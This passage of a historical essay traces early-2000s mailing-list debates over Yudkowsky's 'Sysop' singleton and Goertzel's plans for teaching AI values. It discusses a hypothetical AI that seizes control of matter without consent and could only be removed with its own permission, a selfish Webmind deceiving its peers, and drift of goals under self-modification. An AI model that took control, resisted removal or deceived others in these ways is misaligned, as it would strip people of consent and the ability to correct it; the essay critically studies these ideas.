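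A mind can presumably understand a trait without acquiring it, as a doctor can understand an addiction. Her last doubt is harder to answer. Yudkowsky's book let anyone who wanted to remain an ordinary human do so on Earth, and he later supposed that unmodified biology could probably stay free of the Sysop. But the Sysop would still take control of the rest of the matter in the Solar System, and some people would surely resist that. Yudkowsky's rule about children also does more than stop attacks. Parents may well owe a child a decent life, but someone has to decide what counts as decent, and in this scheme the Sysop would decide for everybody.

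### Consent and its hard cases

The dispute grew sharper on 15 March 2001, after Yudkowsky told Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, how property would work. People would own their "computronium", matter arranged for computing, but would control it through the Sysop's API, the set of requests a program can make of the system it runs on. Any attempt to violate another citizen's rights would return an error.

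In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Gordon Worley (2001) objected that somebody else would tell him what he could do with his own nanobots and computronium. He blamed most of history's problems on people controlling resources that belonged to others. He thought anarchy would work better among superintelligences, because the usual complaint against it is that people are too stupid and too slow. He would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage, though he thought either was better than the present, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inward.

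Worley could accept the risk of a Blight for himself, but in Yudkowsky's scenario he would also be accepting it for his neighbors. If one free person released a Blight, it would also kill the people who preferred to be governed by the AI.

Yudkowsky answered such complaints with what he called his Standing Challenge, which Jim Fehlinger quoted. He asked critics to "Name one concrete thing that you should be able to do" but that a Sysop would forbid. He did not accept intangible answers such as having one's nanobots fully under one's own control. Excluding them made the challenge easier to defend, because Worley was complaining about the lack of such control. A person who may do everything he wants, but only through a system somebody else controls, has lost something many libertarians care about.

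Bradbury offered a concrete case anyway, proposing to manufacture a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and have a built-in memory of agreeing to it. Yudkowsky thought this was probably child abuse but wasn't sure. He thought it might be acceptable if a real woman had freely come to accept being copied, modified and erased for somebody else's pleasure. Justin Corwin asked about a game theory experiment on simulated minds of roughly human intelligence. Most of them would get hurt, and he would erase them all at the end. Yudkowsky told him to run it in too little detail to produce citizens.

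Few people would insist on a right to do either of these things. But the examples show that to enforce a rule against harming people without their consent, the Sysop would have to decide which simulated minds count as people and whether implanted consent is consent. Yudkowsky quoted a subscriber named Emlyn, who said that nobody had any idea what the Sysop would forbid. He replied that what mattered was how far one expected the Sysop to make such decisions correctly.

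Brian Atkins defended the scenario that August by arguing that it rested on consent. A subscriber who wrote as Reason had described a paradox: a free society includes people who want to use their freedom to end it, and it can stop them only by becoming less free. Atkins suggested the Sysop as a solution. He said that it was "volition-based" and that nobody would have to modify their mind or live as a libertarian. Reason asked what would happen if a group used its freedom to dismantle the Sysop and enslave everyone. Atkins answered that the Sysop would prevent this, and that people would face coercion only when they tried to coerce somebody else.

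This is a reasonable defense of the rules, but it does not show that anyone has agreed to be governed by the Sysop. In Brian Atkins's account, consent governs how people treat each other once the Sysop exists, but the Sysop can take over without anyone's consent. A libertarian who believes that legitimate government requires the actual agreement of the governed could approve of every rule and still object to the Sysop.

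### An error that lasts forever

Fehlinger worried about the length of time involved. He reasoned that the Sysop would have to out-think any group of clients that might conspire against it. As the clients grew more capable, it would have to keep enhancing itself, perhaps forever, and might change in a way nobody had foreseen. It would also be more rigid than its clients in one respect, since it could never stop protecting them. He asked whether a person could leave with his own computronium, whether two friends could leave together, and whether all the clients could unanimously abandon the Sysop.

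Yudkowsky replied that the AI, or Sysop, would govern only as long as it judged this the best way to help people. People could leave without it only if the arrangement failed so badly that the AI gave it up. When Corwin asked why he couldn't simply run away, Yudkowsky pointed out that he would have to build his starship from matter in the Solar System, all of which the Sysop would control. Anything he built at another star would spread the same control there. Yudkowsky thought Corwin wouldn't notice the control unless he tried to torture somebody.

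Brian Atkins later told Reason that people could still remove the Sysop by convincing it that this was the most Friendly thing to do. Both answers work only if the AI has made an honest mistake and can recognize a good argument. An AI with faulty goals or judgment would also misjudge the argument for its own removal. People can vote out, fight or flee a human government that has lost its judgment, but they would need the Sysop's permission to do the same to it.

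### Sandberg's arguments against the enlightened despot

When Brian Atkins called the Sysop a "pretty well accepted" scenario, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher in computational neuroscience, wrote "Groupthink warning!" and said that only a very small group accepted it, whose members spent much of their time talking to each other. Atkins then asked the list, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" Sandberg answered on 3 August 2001 with the most careful criticism of the scenario on either list.

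Sandberg argued first that some threats are probably undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing can determine whether they are dangerous. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. The same holds for whether a program will ever do some particular harmful thing. To be certain of safety, a Sysop would have to confine people to technology and culture that it could fully check, which he thought contradicted much of what transhumanists wanted. Otherwise it would have to let some unknown risks through. It might even run into something lethal while searching for threats, after its rules had kept people from dispersing widely enough for some to survive.

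Brian Atkins asked for an example. He thought the Sysop could simulate anything it met that wasn't bigger than itself. In principle he had a point, because Turing's result applies only to machines with unlimited memory, and a machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states to check. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

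Yudkowsky's comparison of the Sysop to an operating system suggests a better defense, because an operating system can block a forbidden action without predicting it. The Sysop could likewise stop a bullet without having foreseen the shot. It would have more trouble with a weapon whose parts each look harmless, or one that depends on physics unknown to it.

Sandberg's second argument was that enlightened despots make bad rulers because "they cannot exist", since no human ruler can have accurate information about what everybody wants. The argument was familiar on a list influenced by Hayek, who had used it against central planning. Sandberg said an AI would have to process about as much information as the whole society does. It would then be a large part of that society and produce a great deal that needed analysis. Whenever anything else became more complex, the AI would have to keep ahead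 of it. He concluded that either growth would have to stop or the society would spend most of its resources monitoring itself.

How serious this problem is depends on how much computing it takes to monitor one unit of computing. If it takes *k* units, and the monitoring must itself be monitored at the same rate, the total is *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on, or *k*/(1 − *k*) for each unit of ordinary activity. Monitoring adds about 11% when *k* is 0.1, uses as much computing as all ordinary activity when *k* is 0.5, and grows without limit when *k* is 1. Sandberg assumed a value near 1, while Brian Atkins assumed a much lower one. Atkins thought the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the smartest being it governed, could store and reuse its verdict on each new thing, and could put copies of itself wherever people went. He expected a stable overhead, like the cost of electricity or government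 today.

Neither of them could estimate *k*. Atkins was right that a guard needs less information than a planner, since preventing a murder doesn't require knowing everyone's preferences. But his argument is weaker for a Sysop that also decides how much a child needs or whether a manufactured companion has really consented.

Sandberg also questioned how Brian Atkins had framed the choice. "Sysop or total death" assumes that certain technologies devastate everything at once, and that the only way to handle them is to keep them in as few hands as possible. Sandberg thought both claims were debatable and that presenting the choice as settled discouraged people from examining them. He compared the Sysop to Bill Joy's relinquishment. He wrote that both are easy to state and grasp, but that Joy's solution couldn't work in practice and the Sysop "hides all the enormous complexity inside the system".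 He warned that opponents could easily use it to portray transhumanists as wanting a computer to rule the world.

Brian Atkins denied making the first assumption, saying he would dislike even a smaller catastrophe that killed 100,000 people. He rejected the second because the Sysop would restrict only the use of a technology against other people. He said he was eager to find something better, but the only alternative he had heard of so far was gambling.

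### When one disaster is final

Sandberg's alternative was an "eternally growing selforganised critical state", in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. He preferred this to stability because "Stable states are dead states." The term "critical state" comes from physics. A pile of sand reaches such a state when one more grain can set off a slide of almost any size, though most slides are small. If Sandberg meant the comparison strictly, it weakens his case, since the largest slides can involve most of the pile. He probably cared more about the "growing" part of the phrase. He admitted that his sketch was messy and hard to analyze, but he thought this made it harder to persuade people, not that it made the idea wrong.

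Brian Atkins had already raised the main difficulty when he wrote that it takes only one Blight to wipe everyone out. A society can learn from a disaster only if somebody survives it. If the risk of a final disaster stays at 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it keeps falling toward zero. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century as people spread out and improve their defenses, the risks add up to only about 2%, and the society has roughly a 98% chance of surviving forever. Sandberg's alternative can therefore work if growth reduces the risk quickly enough. Atkins thought the risk would rise as people became more than human, but neither man offered evidence about the trend.

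Bradbury suggested that one reason for hope was the body's ability to fight off hostile microscopic machines without conscious effort. He also thought an overwhelmingly dangerous AI or mass of nanotechnology would give off enough heat for others to detect it. Brian Atkins asked how he was supposed to develop an immune system against a superintelligence. He wrote that he would have to keep making himself smarter just to stay alive, and that he would not willingly be part of a future that coerced everyone into upgrading. He also asked what would happen to the Amish.

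I think this is Brian Atkins's best argument, because it appeals to liberty.

A world without a ruler also limits what people can do, and it limits the weakest most. Bradbury's own message illustrates the danger, since he asked whether keeping humans intact justified the matter and energy they consumed. Bostrom's later paper *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that freewheeling evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about, and that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. That policy would not have to come from a single AI, so the argument counts against Sandberg's alternative more than it supports the Sysop.

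### Leitl and the laws of physics

In September 2001 Samantha Atkins asked Sandberg what he would do if he were posthuman and ordinary humans kept trying to wipe each other out. Sandberg answered on the 11th that people have a right to their own lives, so he would be justified in interceding in conflicts to try to end them. But he did not think he would be entitled to use force or to alter anyone's mind directly, even as a superintelligence. He preferred to offer rewards and disincentives, but never explained how he would stop a determined killer without force.

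Leitl made a broader moral objection. On 8 June 2002 Yudkowsky quoted him as saying that a very small group would write its idea of consensus into a runaway AI and enforce it through "a despot proxy". Leitl added that day that human consensus is safer because none of the players is omnipotent. The next day he wrote that he objected chiefly to the enforcement, whatever the rules were, and that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil".

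He objected to enforcement that nobody could escape or resist, not to all enforcement. In 2000 he had favored severe penalties for people who wrote dangerous AI, and in 2002 he still wanted seed AI research regulated.

Yudkowsky argued that the laws of physics are absolute too, yet nobody resents them or
calls them "intrinsically evil". He saw no moral difference between stopping a gunman with an API error and threatening him with life in prison, except that the error works better and causes less fear and pain. Society already tries to prevent slavery, he argued, so making it impossible could hardly be worse. But he called it entirely evil to change people's thoughts to stop them from wanting to do wrong.

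The comparison with physics is weaker than the one with prison. Nobody chose the law of gravity, can change it, or has to decide whom it covers, whereas the Sysop's rules would depend on the continuing judgment of a mind that could have decided otherwise. Some political philosophers hold that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used.

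Imperfect enforcement also lets people break unjust laws, a benefit Yudkowsky overlooked. In the 1850s, American law required people to return escaped slaves, and many broke it. A system that perfectly enforced the laws of that time would have made slavery impossible to escape. Perfect enforcement looks attractive in Yudkowsky's example because he assumes the rule is right. Leitl's objection is strongest when the rule is wrong and nobody in charge knows it.

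Yudkowsky answered that even a two-thirds majority of every sentient being on Earth could make a moral error, and he thought it made no difference whether a moral system ran on one node or many. It does matter after an error, because people who disagree with a majority can keep arguing, disobey or move away. Yudkowsky also thought he would have more choices inside a Friendly singleton, a single agent with final control over everything, than he had under existing societies and physical limits. He may have been right about the number of choices, but Leitl was complaining about who would make the final decisions.

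### Friendly AI without the Sysop

By then the Singularity Institute had largely stopped promoting the Sysop scenario. Brian Atkins told Sandberg in August 2001 that the institute had removed nearly all references to it from its website months earlier and now spoke of a "Transition Guide". In a December message quoted by Jeff Bone on SL4, Atkins said the institute was not building a Sysop but trying to build a mind with a low risk of unFriendliness, which would choose what to become. In June 2002 Yudkowsky told Leitl that the Sysop was logically separate from Friendly AI and that he had already stopped talking about it. "I should never have raised the damn subject in the first place," he wrote, if it was going to keep people from seeing the basic principles of Friendly AI.

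Someone could build an AI with Friendliness as its supergoal that advised people and cured diseases without governing anyone. More's dislike of total control, Worley's complaint about property and Sandberg's calculation of the resources needed to watch a whole society would not apply to such an AI. If these objections are sound, a Friendly AI should be able to recognize that. Yudkowsky told Leitl that whichever of them was thinking clearly would have the argument that persuaded the AI.

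This reply assumes that the AI's builders have succeeded. Samantha Atkins had asked where the AI's goals would come from and how anyone would discover a bad one in time. Those questions apply to any powerful AI, whether or not it governs, and so does Fehlinger's worry about a mind that changes over a very long time. Bone thought the institute's case was circular, because it answered doubts about what the AI might do by saying that a Friendly AI would not do it. He also thought that nobody could define the "most perfect universe" in a way everyone would accept. Even so, he called the project the best shot available.

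Undecidable threats also matter here, though less directly, because an AI that rewrites itself may consider new versions that it cannot fully check. If it makes only changes it understands, it may improve more slowly than a less careful rival.

Yudkowsky had written that a seed AI team does not build a singleton, but builds an AI that "must, if necessary, be able to serve as a singleton", and that humans should not decide whether it becomes one. Leitl pointed out that anyone who makes the entity that decides is also making a decision. Yudkowsky replied that this gave him no undue influence, because a Friendly AI would treat its programmers as sample humans with no special claim on its goals. That might keep the AI from serving its makers, but everyone else would still depend on a choice that a few people had made without asking them. Bill Hibbard soon objected on democratic grounds to leaving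 that choice to a private group.

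## Ben Goertzel's plan to build first and teach ethics by experience

Unlike most of the people who argued with Yudkowsky about the Sysop, Ben Goertzel was building a general AI, and he engaged with the proposal more closely than any other developer. In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2010) recalls that 45 people worked on general AI at Webmind, his company in New York, between 1998 and 2001. He then continued the work with a smaller group at a new company, Novamente, and later with OpenCog, an open-source project that began with Novamente's code. He describes all three as stages of one design that he had been refining since about 1996.

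Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000. Goertzel's 2025 reply to a book by Yudkowsky, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, says that Yudkowsky wanted the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed Goertzel a new programming language, Flare, that he was developing to create AGI. Goertzel calls this a contradiction, but it was less of one in 2000, when Yudkowsky wanted AI to come soon and objected to building it without careful work on its goals.

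### Compassionate Webminds and a selfish one

On 1 October 2000 someone on SL4 asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI or about what people might do with an AI they could control. Goertzel replied that he was not very worried about AI becoming evil through its own motives, but did worry about evil humans using it. He argued that AIs on the internet would not grow up in "a predator-prey ecosystem" but would succeed by being useful to people, so they would have no built-in urge to kill or to lead the pack. He did not know what their psychology would be like once they were no longer mainly servants.

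This is a good reason not to expect aggression, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry from the previous month that a superintelligence with no ill will might still use people for spare parts.

Goertzel added an excerpt from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, about a future society of Webminds. Programmers would make each Webmind compassionate by having its happiness rise when it sensed that those it dealt with were happy. Goertzel thought that with no other motive, they would become "a community of morons" babbling at each other in mutual support. So they would also get happiness from creating patterns and satisfying users, and would pay each other for intelligent answers. Simulations had supported his hunch that compassion would then make the whole community smarter, but nobody had yet built a large network of Webminds.

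A single selfish Webmind could ruin this arrangement. It would have an advantage over its compassionate neighbors and could in effect make itself king, and others would then see the value of selfishness. Goertzel considered a global authority that would let only compassionate Webminds onto the internet. He called this "benevolent fascism" and thought it would never work, because nobody owns the internet. The only alternative he saw was ostracism, in which compassionate Webminds would refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when a deal would benefit them in the short term.

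Suppose a compassionate Webmind gains 3 from each dealing and a selfish one gains 5. If the others recognize the selfish one and turn it away more than 40% of the time, it averages less than 3 and does worse than a compassionate one. If they also mistakenly turn away compassionate Webminds 10% of the time, those average only 2.7, and the selfish one must be turned away more than 46% of the time to do worse. Goertzel expected both kinds of error. He thought selfish Webminds would learn to fool the others, and some compassionate ones would give the wrong signals and suffer for it, which reminded him of his own years in middle school and high school.

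He did not expect greater intelligence to help much. Smarter members of a society would be better at both recognizing goodness and faking it, and he guessed that the two effects would roughly cancel out. He placed more hope in adaptability, since Webminds might be able to rewrite themselves when their habits caused trouble.

Ostracism can discipline a Webmind only if it needs the other Webminds. One that could improve itself quickly without them would lose nothing by being shunned, so the remedy depends on a slow takeoff. On 24 October, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that Goertzel seemed to imagine a Friendly AI that grew smarter slowly and still worked within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very fast rise in intelligence was more likely, or at least that it made sense to overdesign for one.

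Goertzel praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and by May 2002 he was saying that a hard takeoff was plausible and that this alone made the morality of AI more urgent. But he did not accept Yudkowsky's design.

### How Friendliness could drift

On 8 March 2002, after Yudkowsky asked for an account of Novamente's goals, Goertzel sent SL4 *Novamente goal system*, an unpolished section of a book in progress. Novamente represented its knowledge and goals as a network of nodes and links, and no single goal had to stand above the rest. Its programmers could still approximate Yudkowsky's arrangement by constantly pumping activation into a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to link its other goals to that node as subgoals.

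Goertzel doubted that this would keep a self-modifying AI friendly. While changing itself to stay Friendly, the AI might make a small error that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then use this worse judgment to choose its next change. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point, and that the AI's notion of Friendliness might then get steadily worse. Even without any definite error, that notion might slowly drift.

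An obvious remedy is to give the AI a second goal of keeping its concept of Friendliness from changing substantially. Goertzel thought this would be extremely difficult, because each concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to the others. The Friendliness node could look the same after everything connected to it had changed. Similarly, a law against "cruel" punishment can keep its wording for centuries while judges come to forbid different things under it.

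Goertzel suggested that constant contact with friendly humans might be the only way to keep an AI's concept of friendliness stable. People who often interact tend to keep the same definitions, and an AI that belonged to a human community might too.

A simple calculation shows why human contact could matter so much. Suppose each revision moves the AI's idea of Friendliness one unit, in either direction at random. After 1,000 revisions, the idea will typically be about 32 units from where it started. If people remove a tenth of the accumulated error before each revision, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 units. But this works only while the AI listens to people and they can tell that it is wrong. A much smarter AI might meet neither condition, and Goertzel admitted that human contact was no "demonstrable panacea".

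### The dual network

Two months later, Goertzel proposed an alternative in *Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002). He said he could not do justice to the "breadth and depth" of Yudkowsky's thinking, then rejected its central feature, Friendliness as the top goal.

He starts by distinguishing basic values from the values that people derive from them. Nearly all humans value human life, but they derive very different rules from it. Most Americans accepted capital punishment, for example, while people in many other countries considered it barbaric. Which values are basic also depends on the mind. Valuing human life is basic for people, but an AI whose basic value was life in general might treat it as a special case, much as people treat the value of cows.

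Derived values also strengthen basic ones, so values do not form a strict hierarchy. Goertzel thought that a mind combines a hierarchy, in which some parts control others, with a heterarchy, a web of connections in which no part controls the rest. He called this combination a dual network and had proposed it in several books as one of the essential structures of mind. In a dual network, the higher parts are more abstract, and more abstract parts tend to control more specific ones. For example, the part of a mind that deals with animals in general would have considerable control over the parts that deal with dogs and cats.

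Yudkowsky's design put a concrete value, being good to humans, at the top, with more general values serving it. Goertzel thought the most abstract values belonged at the top. He believed that complex systems naturally settle into the dual-network form, so a self-modifying AI would soon rearrange its values to fit it. In his view, starting with Friendliness at the top would virtually guarantee an upheaval, and Friendliness was also an unnatural value for a mind very unlike ours. Values that already fit the dual-network form would be more likely to survive. He acknowledged that the dual network was only a hypothesis, but thought his objections were at least as well founded as Yudkowsky's case.

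Next he asked which values programmers could build in. The values he called Easy were abstract enough to measure mathematically, such as creating new patterns, maintaining diversity and preserving patterns that had proved valuable. The Hard values involved life and happiness, which a young AI would not know how to recognize, so teachers would have to supply these values. Novamente's simplest goal was to satisfy a component called the PleasureNode, which was loosely equivalent to the signals that carry pleasure to a human brain. The programmers had connected the PleasureNode to the Easy values.

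### Teaching an AI to value human happiness

Human happiness is one of the Hard values, and Goertzel's plan for it would work roughly like this.

1. The young system enjoys finding new patterns, because its programmers have connected them to its PleasureNode. It has no idea what a happy person is, so they cannot write code that rewards it for making one.
2. The programmers give it senses good enough to detect signs of emotion. Humans are born with a great deal of brain circuitry for this, especially for recognizing faces. Novamente had nothing similar, and Goertzel had put off that work for at least a couple of years.
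3. Its teachers get a way to raise its pleasure directly, and they use it when the system is around happy people. After many repetitions it forms a concept of human happiness and learns to value it.
4. They teach it in the same way that the happiness of other living and intelligent beings is valuable. "Be good to humans" then becomes one application of a broader value.
5. The system begins to redesign itself. Goertzel hoped that the abstract values above the taught ones would help to keep them in place.

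He also considered a shortcut in which programmers would wait until the AI had its own concept of human happiness and then connect that concept to the PleasureNode. But the concept would be spread over many nodes and links, so they might have trouble finding it, and connecting it might distort it. He expected later self-modification to undo the change anyway. Teachers face a timing problem too, because they can't attach a value to a concept before the AI has it, and by then the mind may be too complex for people to influence usefully.

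Goertzel thought the Easy values were more likely to last, but that the Hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival".

That ranking should have worried him more than it did, because the Easy values do very little to protect people. An AI can create new and varied patterns with no humans around. Goertzel warned that it might reach superhuman intelligence in mathematics or astronomy without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy. Suppose an abstract value has a 90% chance of surviving self-modification but, if it survives, only a 20% chance of leading the AI to treat people well, while "be good to humans" has a 30% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of working if it does. The abstract value then protects people 18% of the time and the concrete one 27%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why durability alone isn't enough. Goertzel wanted both kinds of value, but human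 safety in his plan depends mainly on the kind he expected to be less durable.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 6 May that Goertzel was confusing the structure of categories with the structure of events. "Animal" is above "dog" because it covers more things, whereas a goal is above a subgoal because the subgoal helps bring it about. An abstract category therefore need not be anyone's final goal.

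Yudkowsky argued that goals usually involve categories of middling abstraction, which psychologists call basic-level categories. "Chair" is an example. People can picture a chair and know how to sit on one, but they have no single picture of furniture and rarely need to think about a particular model of kitchen chair. He thought that much of Friendliness involved concepts at this level for humans, and that an AI could come to see them the same way. Even if the key concepts were highly abstract, he saw no great difficulty in keeping them stable as long as the AI kept getting feedback and could connect them to concrete things. The feedback could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes or no button.

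The distinction between the two structures is a serious problem for Goertzel's argument. A mother may study medicine, an abstract subject, because she wants to cure one particular child. Goertzel's own essay suggests "value and protect children" as a basic human value, and that is hardly more abstract than being good to humans. If he answered that evolution built this value into humans and that a self-modifying mind would not keep it, he would need some reason other than the structure of human minds to expect abstract values to rise to the top.

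But Yudkowsky dismissed the difficulty of stability too quickly. Feedback from a button helps only if the AI keeps caring what the button means, and Goertzel had asked in March what would happen if it stopped caring.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed more than their language suggests. Both expected an AI to learn what was good through interaction with people, and Goertzel noted that *Creating Friendly AI* already described such training in detail. They disagreed about which value to put first and how much anyone could know in advance.

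### Weather and the need for experiments

They had argued about the second point a few days earlier, in a thread on the stability of supergoals. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 3 May, Goertzel compared an AI's goals to the weather. Scientists had once liked to make informal arguments about the stability of weather systems, until Edward Lorenz's work, which became well known in the 1970s, showed that these systems could be chaotic, with tiny differences growing into large ones. Goertzel thought that intuitions about the stability of goals were very likely to be wrong too. He suspected that real study of the subject would begin only when researchers could experiment with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

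Yudkowsky questioned whether to think of a Friendly AI as a complex dynamical system at all, because he expected it to be an intelligent being that made choices. He argued that anyone who saw its self-improvement as random drift would miss the forces that kept it from being random, and so could not build it. Its makers would have "screwed up the job completely", he wrote, if an observer saw in the finished AI only a goal system following complicated dynamics, and not a mind trying to improve itself.

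This describes what success would look like, but not how to achieve it. A mind that makes choices can correct its drift if it still knows its original goal, but if its standard has changed, it will deliberately choose according to the new one.

Goertzel's warning also applies to his own theory, because his claim that minds settle into dual networks was another untested prediction about stability. Some features of a chaotic system are also predictable. No one can forecast New York's weather for a particular day next year, but July will be warmer than January. An AI's Friendliness might be as predictable as the difference between seasons or as unpredictable as a single day's weather, and neither man had evidence about which.

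In experiments with AIs as clever as chimpanzees, researchers could watch taught values change over many revisions and find out whether abstract values really last longer. But they could not observe the most important step, when the AI becomes able to understand and resist its teachers, so Goertzel's method depends on results from weak systems also holding for strong ones.

### The "Scary Idea"

The disagreement remained friendly enough for the two sides to work together. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Novamente jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, and Goertzel became the institute's director of research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. His 2025 essay dates this job to the "early aughts", but his 2010 account was written closer to the events. The institute later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and he gave up the title.

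In October 2010 Goertzel estimated on his blog that 33 people with about $25 million could build an AI with a toddler's abilities in roughly five years. Readers influenced by the Singularity Institute told him they hoped he would fail, because success would kill everybody. One wrote that going ahead without being 100% sure it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

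The Scary Idea is that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, will probably end the human race. Goertzel could not find a clear argument for it, so he put one together from what people at the institute had told him.

| Premise | Goertzel's response |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, but greater intelligence might bring a feeling of connection with other minds |
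| Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy would soon go wrong | Doubtful, since human values have changed throughout history and seem robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level | Possible, but only after an AI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path there should be gradual |
| A hard takeoff from an AI without a provably Friendly design would very probably be fatal | Unknown until people have experimented with early AGIs |

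He was right that showing something to be possible does not show it to be likely. His second response is the weakest, because although human values have changed a great deal, the humans who held them had the same biology throughout. In a 2002 essay he had used the variety of human moral codes to argue the opposite, that a mind built on different principles could not be expected to arrive at ours by itself. He was also more pessimistic than Yudkowsky in that essay about whether a carefully designed goal would last. He rated the chances of Yudkowsky's scheme failing under self-modification as "extremely high", while Yudkowsky apparently thought them fairly low.

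Goertzel thought provably safe AGI was probably infeasible, for reasons beyond the mathematical limits Legg had raised. A proof about a physical machine relies on current physics, which scientists may revise. Nobody knew how to turn everyday ideas of safety into a precise goal. He also suspected that any mind running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals through every revision, but it would need far too much computing power.

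Instead he proposed to build artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots, study their ethics along with their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and keep dangerous technology in check. The plan is attractive because people would know much more when they made that decision. But later in the same essay Goertzel says that the human race is not going to halt technological progress voluntarily, and if he was right, a collective pause was never possible.

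His other reason for not waiting was that many people die each day, and he expected advanced AGI to cure diseases and help people survive the dangers of other technologies.

Hanson, in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, agreed that there was little point in trying to prevent unfriendly AI any time soon, but for different reasons. He still doubted that a single machine could take over the world, and he doubted even more that a small, secretive team could constrain it if it did. But he thought it likely that growth would suddenly speed up and that competition would produce machines with values we dislike. He found this acceptable, if not ideal, and thought that attempting world government to stop it would be riskier.

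### Explicit goals and a slower start

By 2012 Goertzel had moved closer to Yudkowsky on the structure of an AI's goals. In a paper that year, Goertzel and Pitt recommended that developers give an AGI one or more explicit, human-friendly top goals, keep them relatively stable and have the system derive its subgoals from them. Ten years earlier Goertzel had called it unwise to put Friendliness at the top. He kept some of his earlier view, since he and Pitt embedded each goal in a network of related concepts and let the system do some things without any explicit goal.

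The paper justified the change by arguing that humans are a poor model. People pick up goals and drop them, and often abuse power when nobody restrains them, so a human-like goal system would be dangerous in a far more capable mind.

The teaching plan had also become more detailed. Human players in a game world would serve as OpenCog's teachers, and the system would seek their approval from the start. It would learn from particular episodes, from imitation and from explained principles, in an order suited to its development. For example, it would learn to share before its teachers lectured it on justice. The system would also observe how its teachers treated each other, so they would have to follow the rules they taught.

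Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a program should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to find shared values themselves, through long discussions between opponents, like the ones that helped end apartheid in South Africa. They admitted that the internet mostly encouraged the opposite.

They also returned to Goertzel's society of Webminds, now describing it as a community of AGIs that could correct any member that went wrong. This time they conceded that such a community "is no protection against" a member that undergoes a hard takeoff. To reduce that danger, they wanted self-improvement to begin slowly, in an AI with a strong built-in motive to consult others about changes to itself.

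Goertzel and Pitt's last recommendation was to develop AGI sooner. They argued that as computers and programming tools improve, people will be able to turn the same ideas into working AI faster, so starting early leaves more time for ethics to keep up. Yudkowsky had used much the same premise in 2001 to argue for early work on Friendliness. Goertzel and Pitt wanted building to start early too, because they thought a useful theory of AI ethics had to develop alongside working systems.

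The argument fails if early success speeds everybody up, as Goertzel had hoped it would in 2010. He wanted a demonstration so impressive that, like Sputnik, it would bring in money for his project and many others.

### A stupid goal

In early 2012 Goertzel debated these questions by email with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) includes an exchange about an imaginary AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser asked what that meant. He said the goal was stupid by human standards, but an AI that had it would have no reason to change it.

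Goertzel reasoned that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so a real mind would probably do much of its work through other processes. These would interact with the world around it and might move it away from some goals and toward others. He predicted that a highly intelligent system that was free to revise its top goals in light of experience would be very unlikely to end up with the Mickey Mouse goal, but he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

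Even if Goertzel was right that experience can lead an AI to abandon a silly goal, that wouldn't make people safe, because it could abandon a kind goal in the same way. He would have to show that minds drift toward goals that are good for humans. An AI could give up Mickey Mouse for a much more sophisticated goal that still disregarded human welfare.

Goertzel had a better answer to the argument about random minds. In 2010 Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, told a class Goertzel was teaching at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with goals that looked friendly and then raise it with care. By his account, she then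 retreated to the claim that the risk was not zero and people should be careful.

He is right that developers choose from a tiny and unusual part of the range of possible minds, but they still need to know how much of that part is safe, and they can't learn this from their own good intentions. Goertzel asked the institute to give a rigorous argument for its Scary Idea, give up the claim, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the idea was commonly held there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after working through the reasoning. Goertzel said that he would stop his own work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

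### His answer in 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel replied on 1 October and said that the core of his response was not new. He repeated his charge that Yudkowsky leaps from "might" to "almost certainly", and his point that nobody picks minds at random. He wrote that people would create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025), who remembered both men from a mailing list of the late 1990s, agreed with nearly all of Goertzel's reply.

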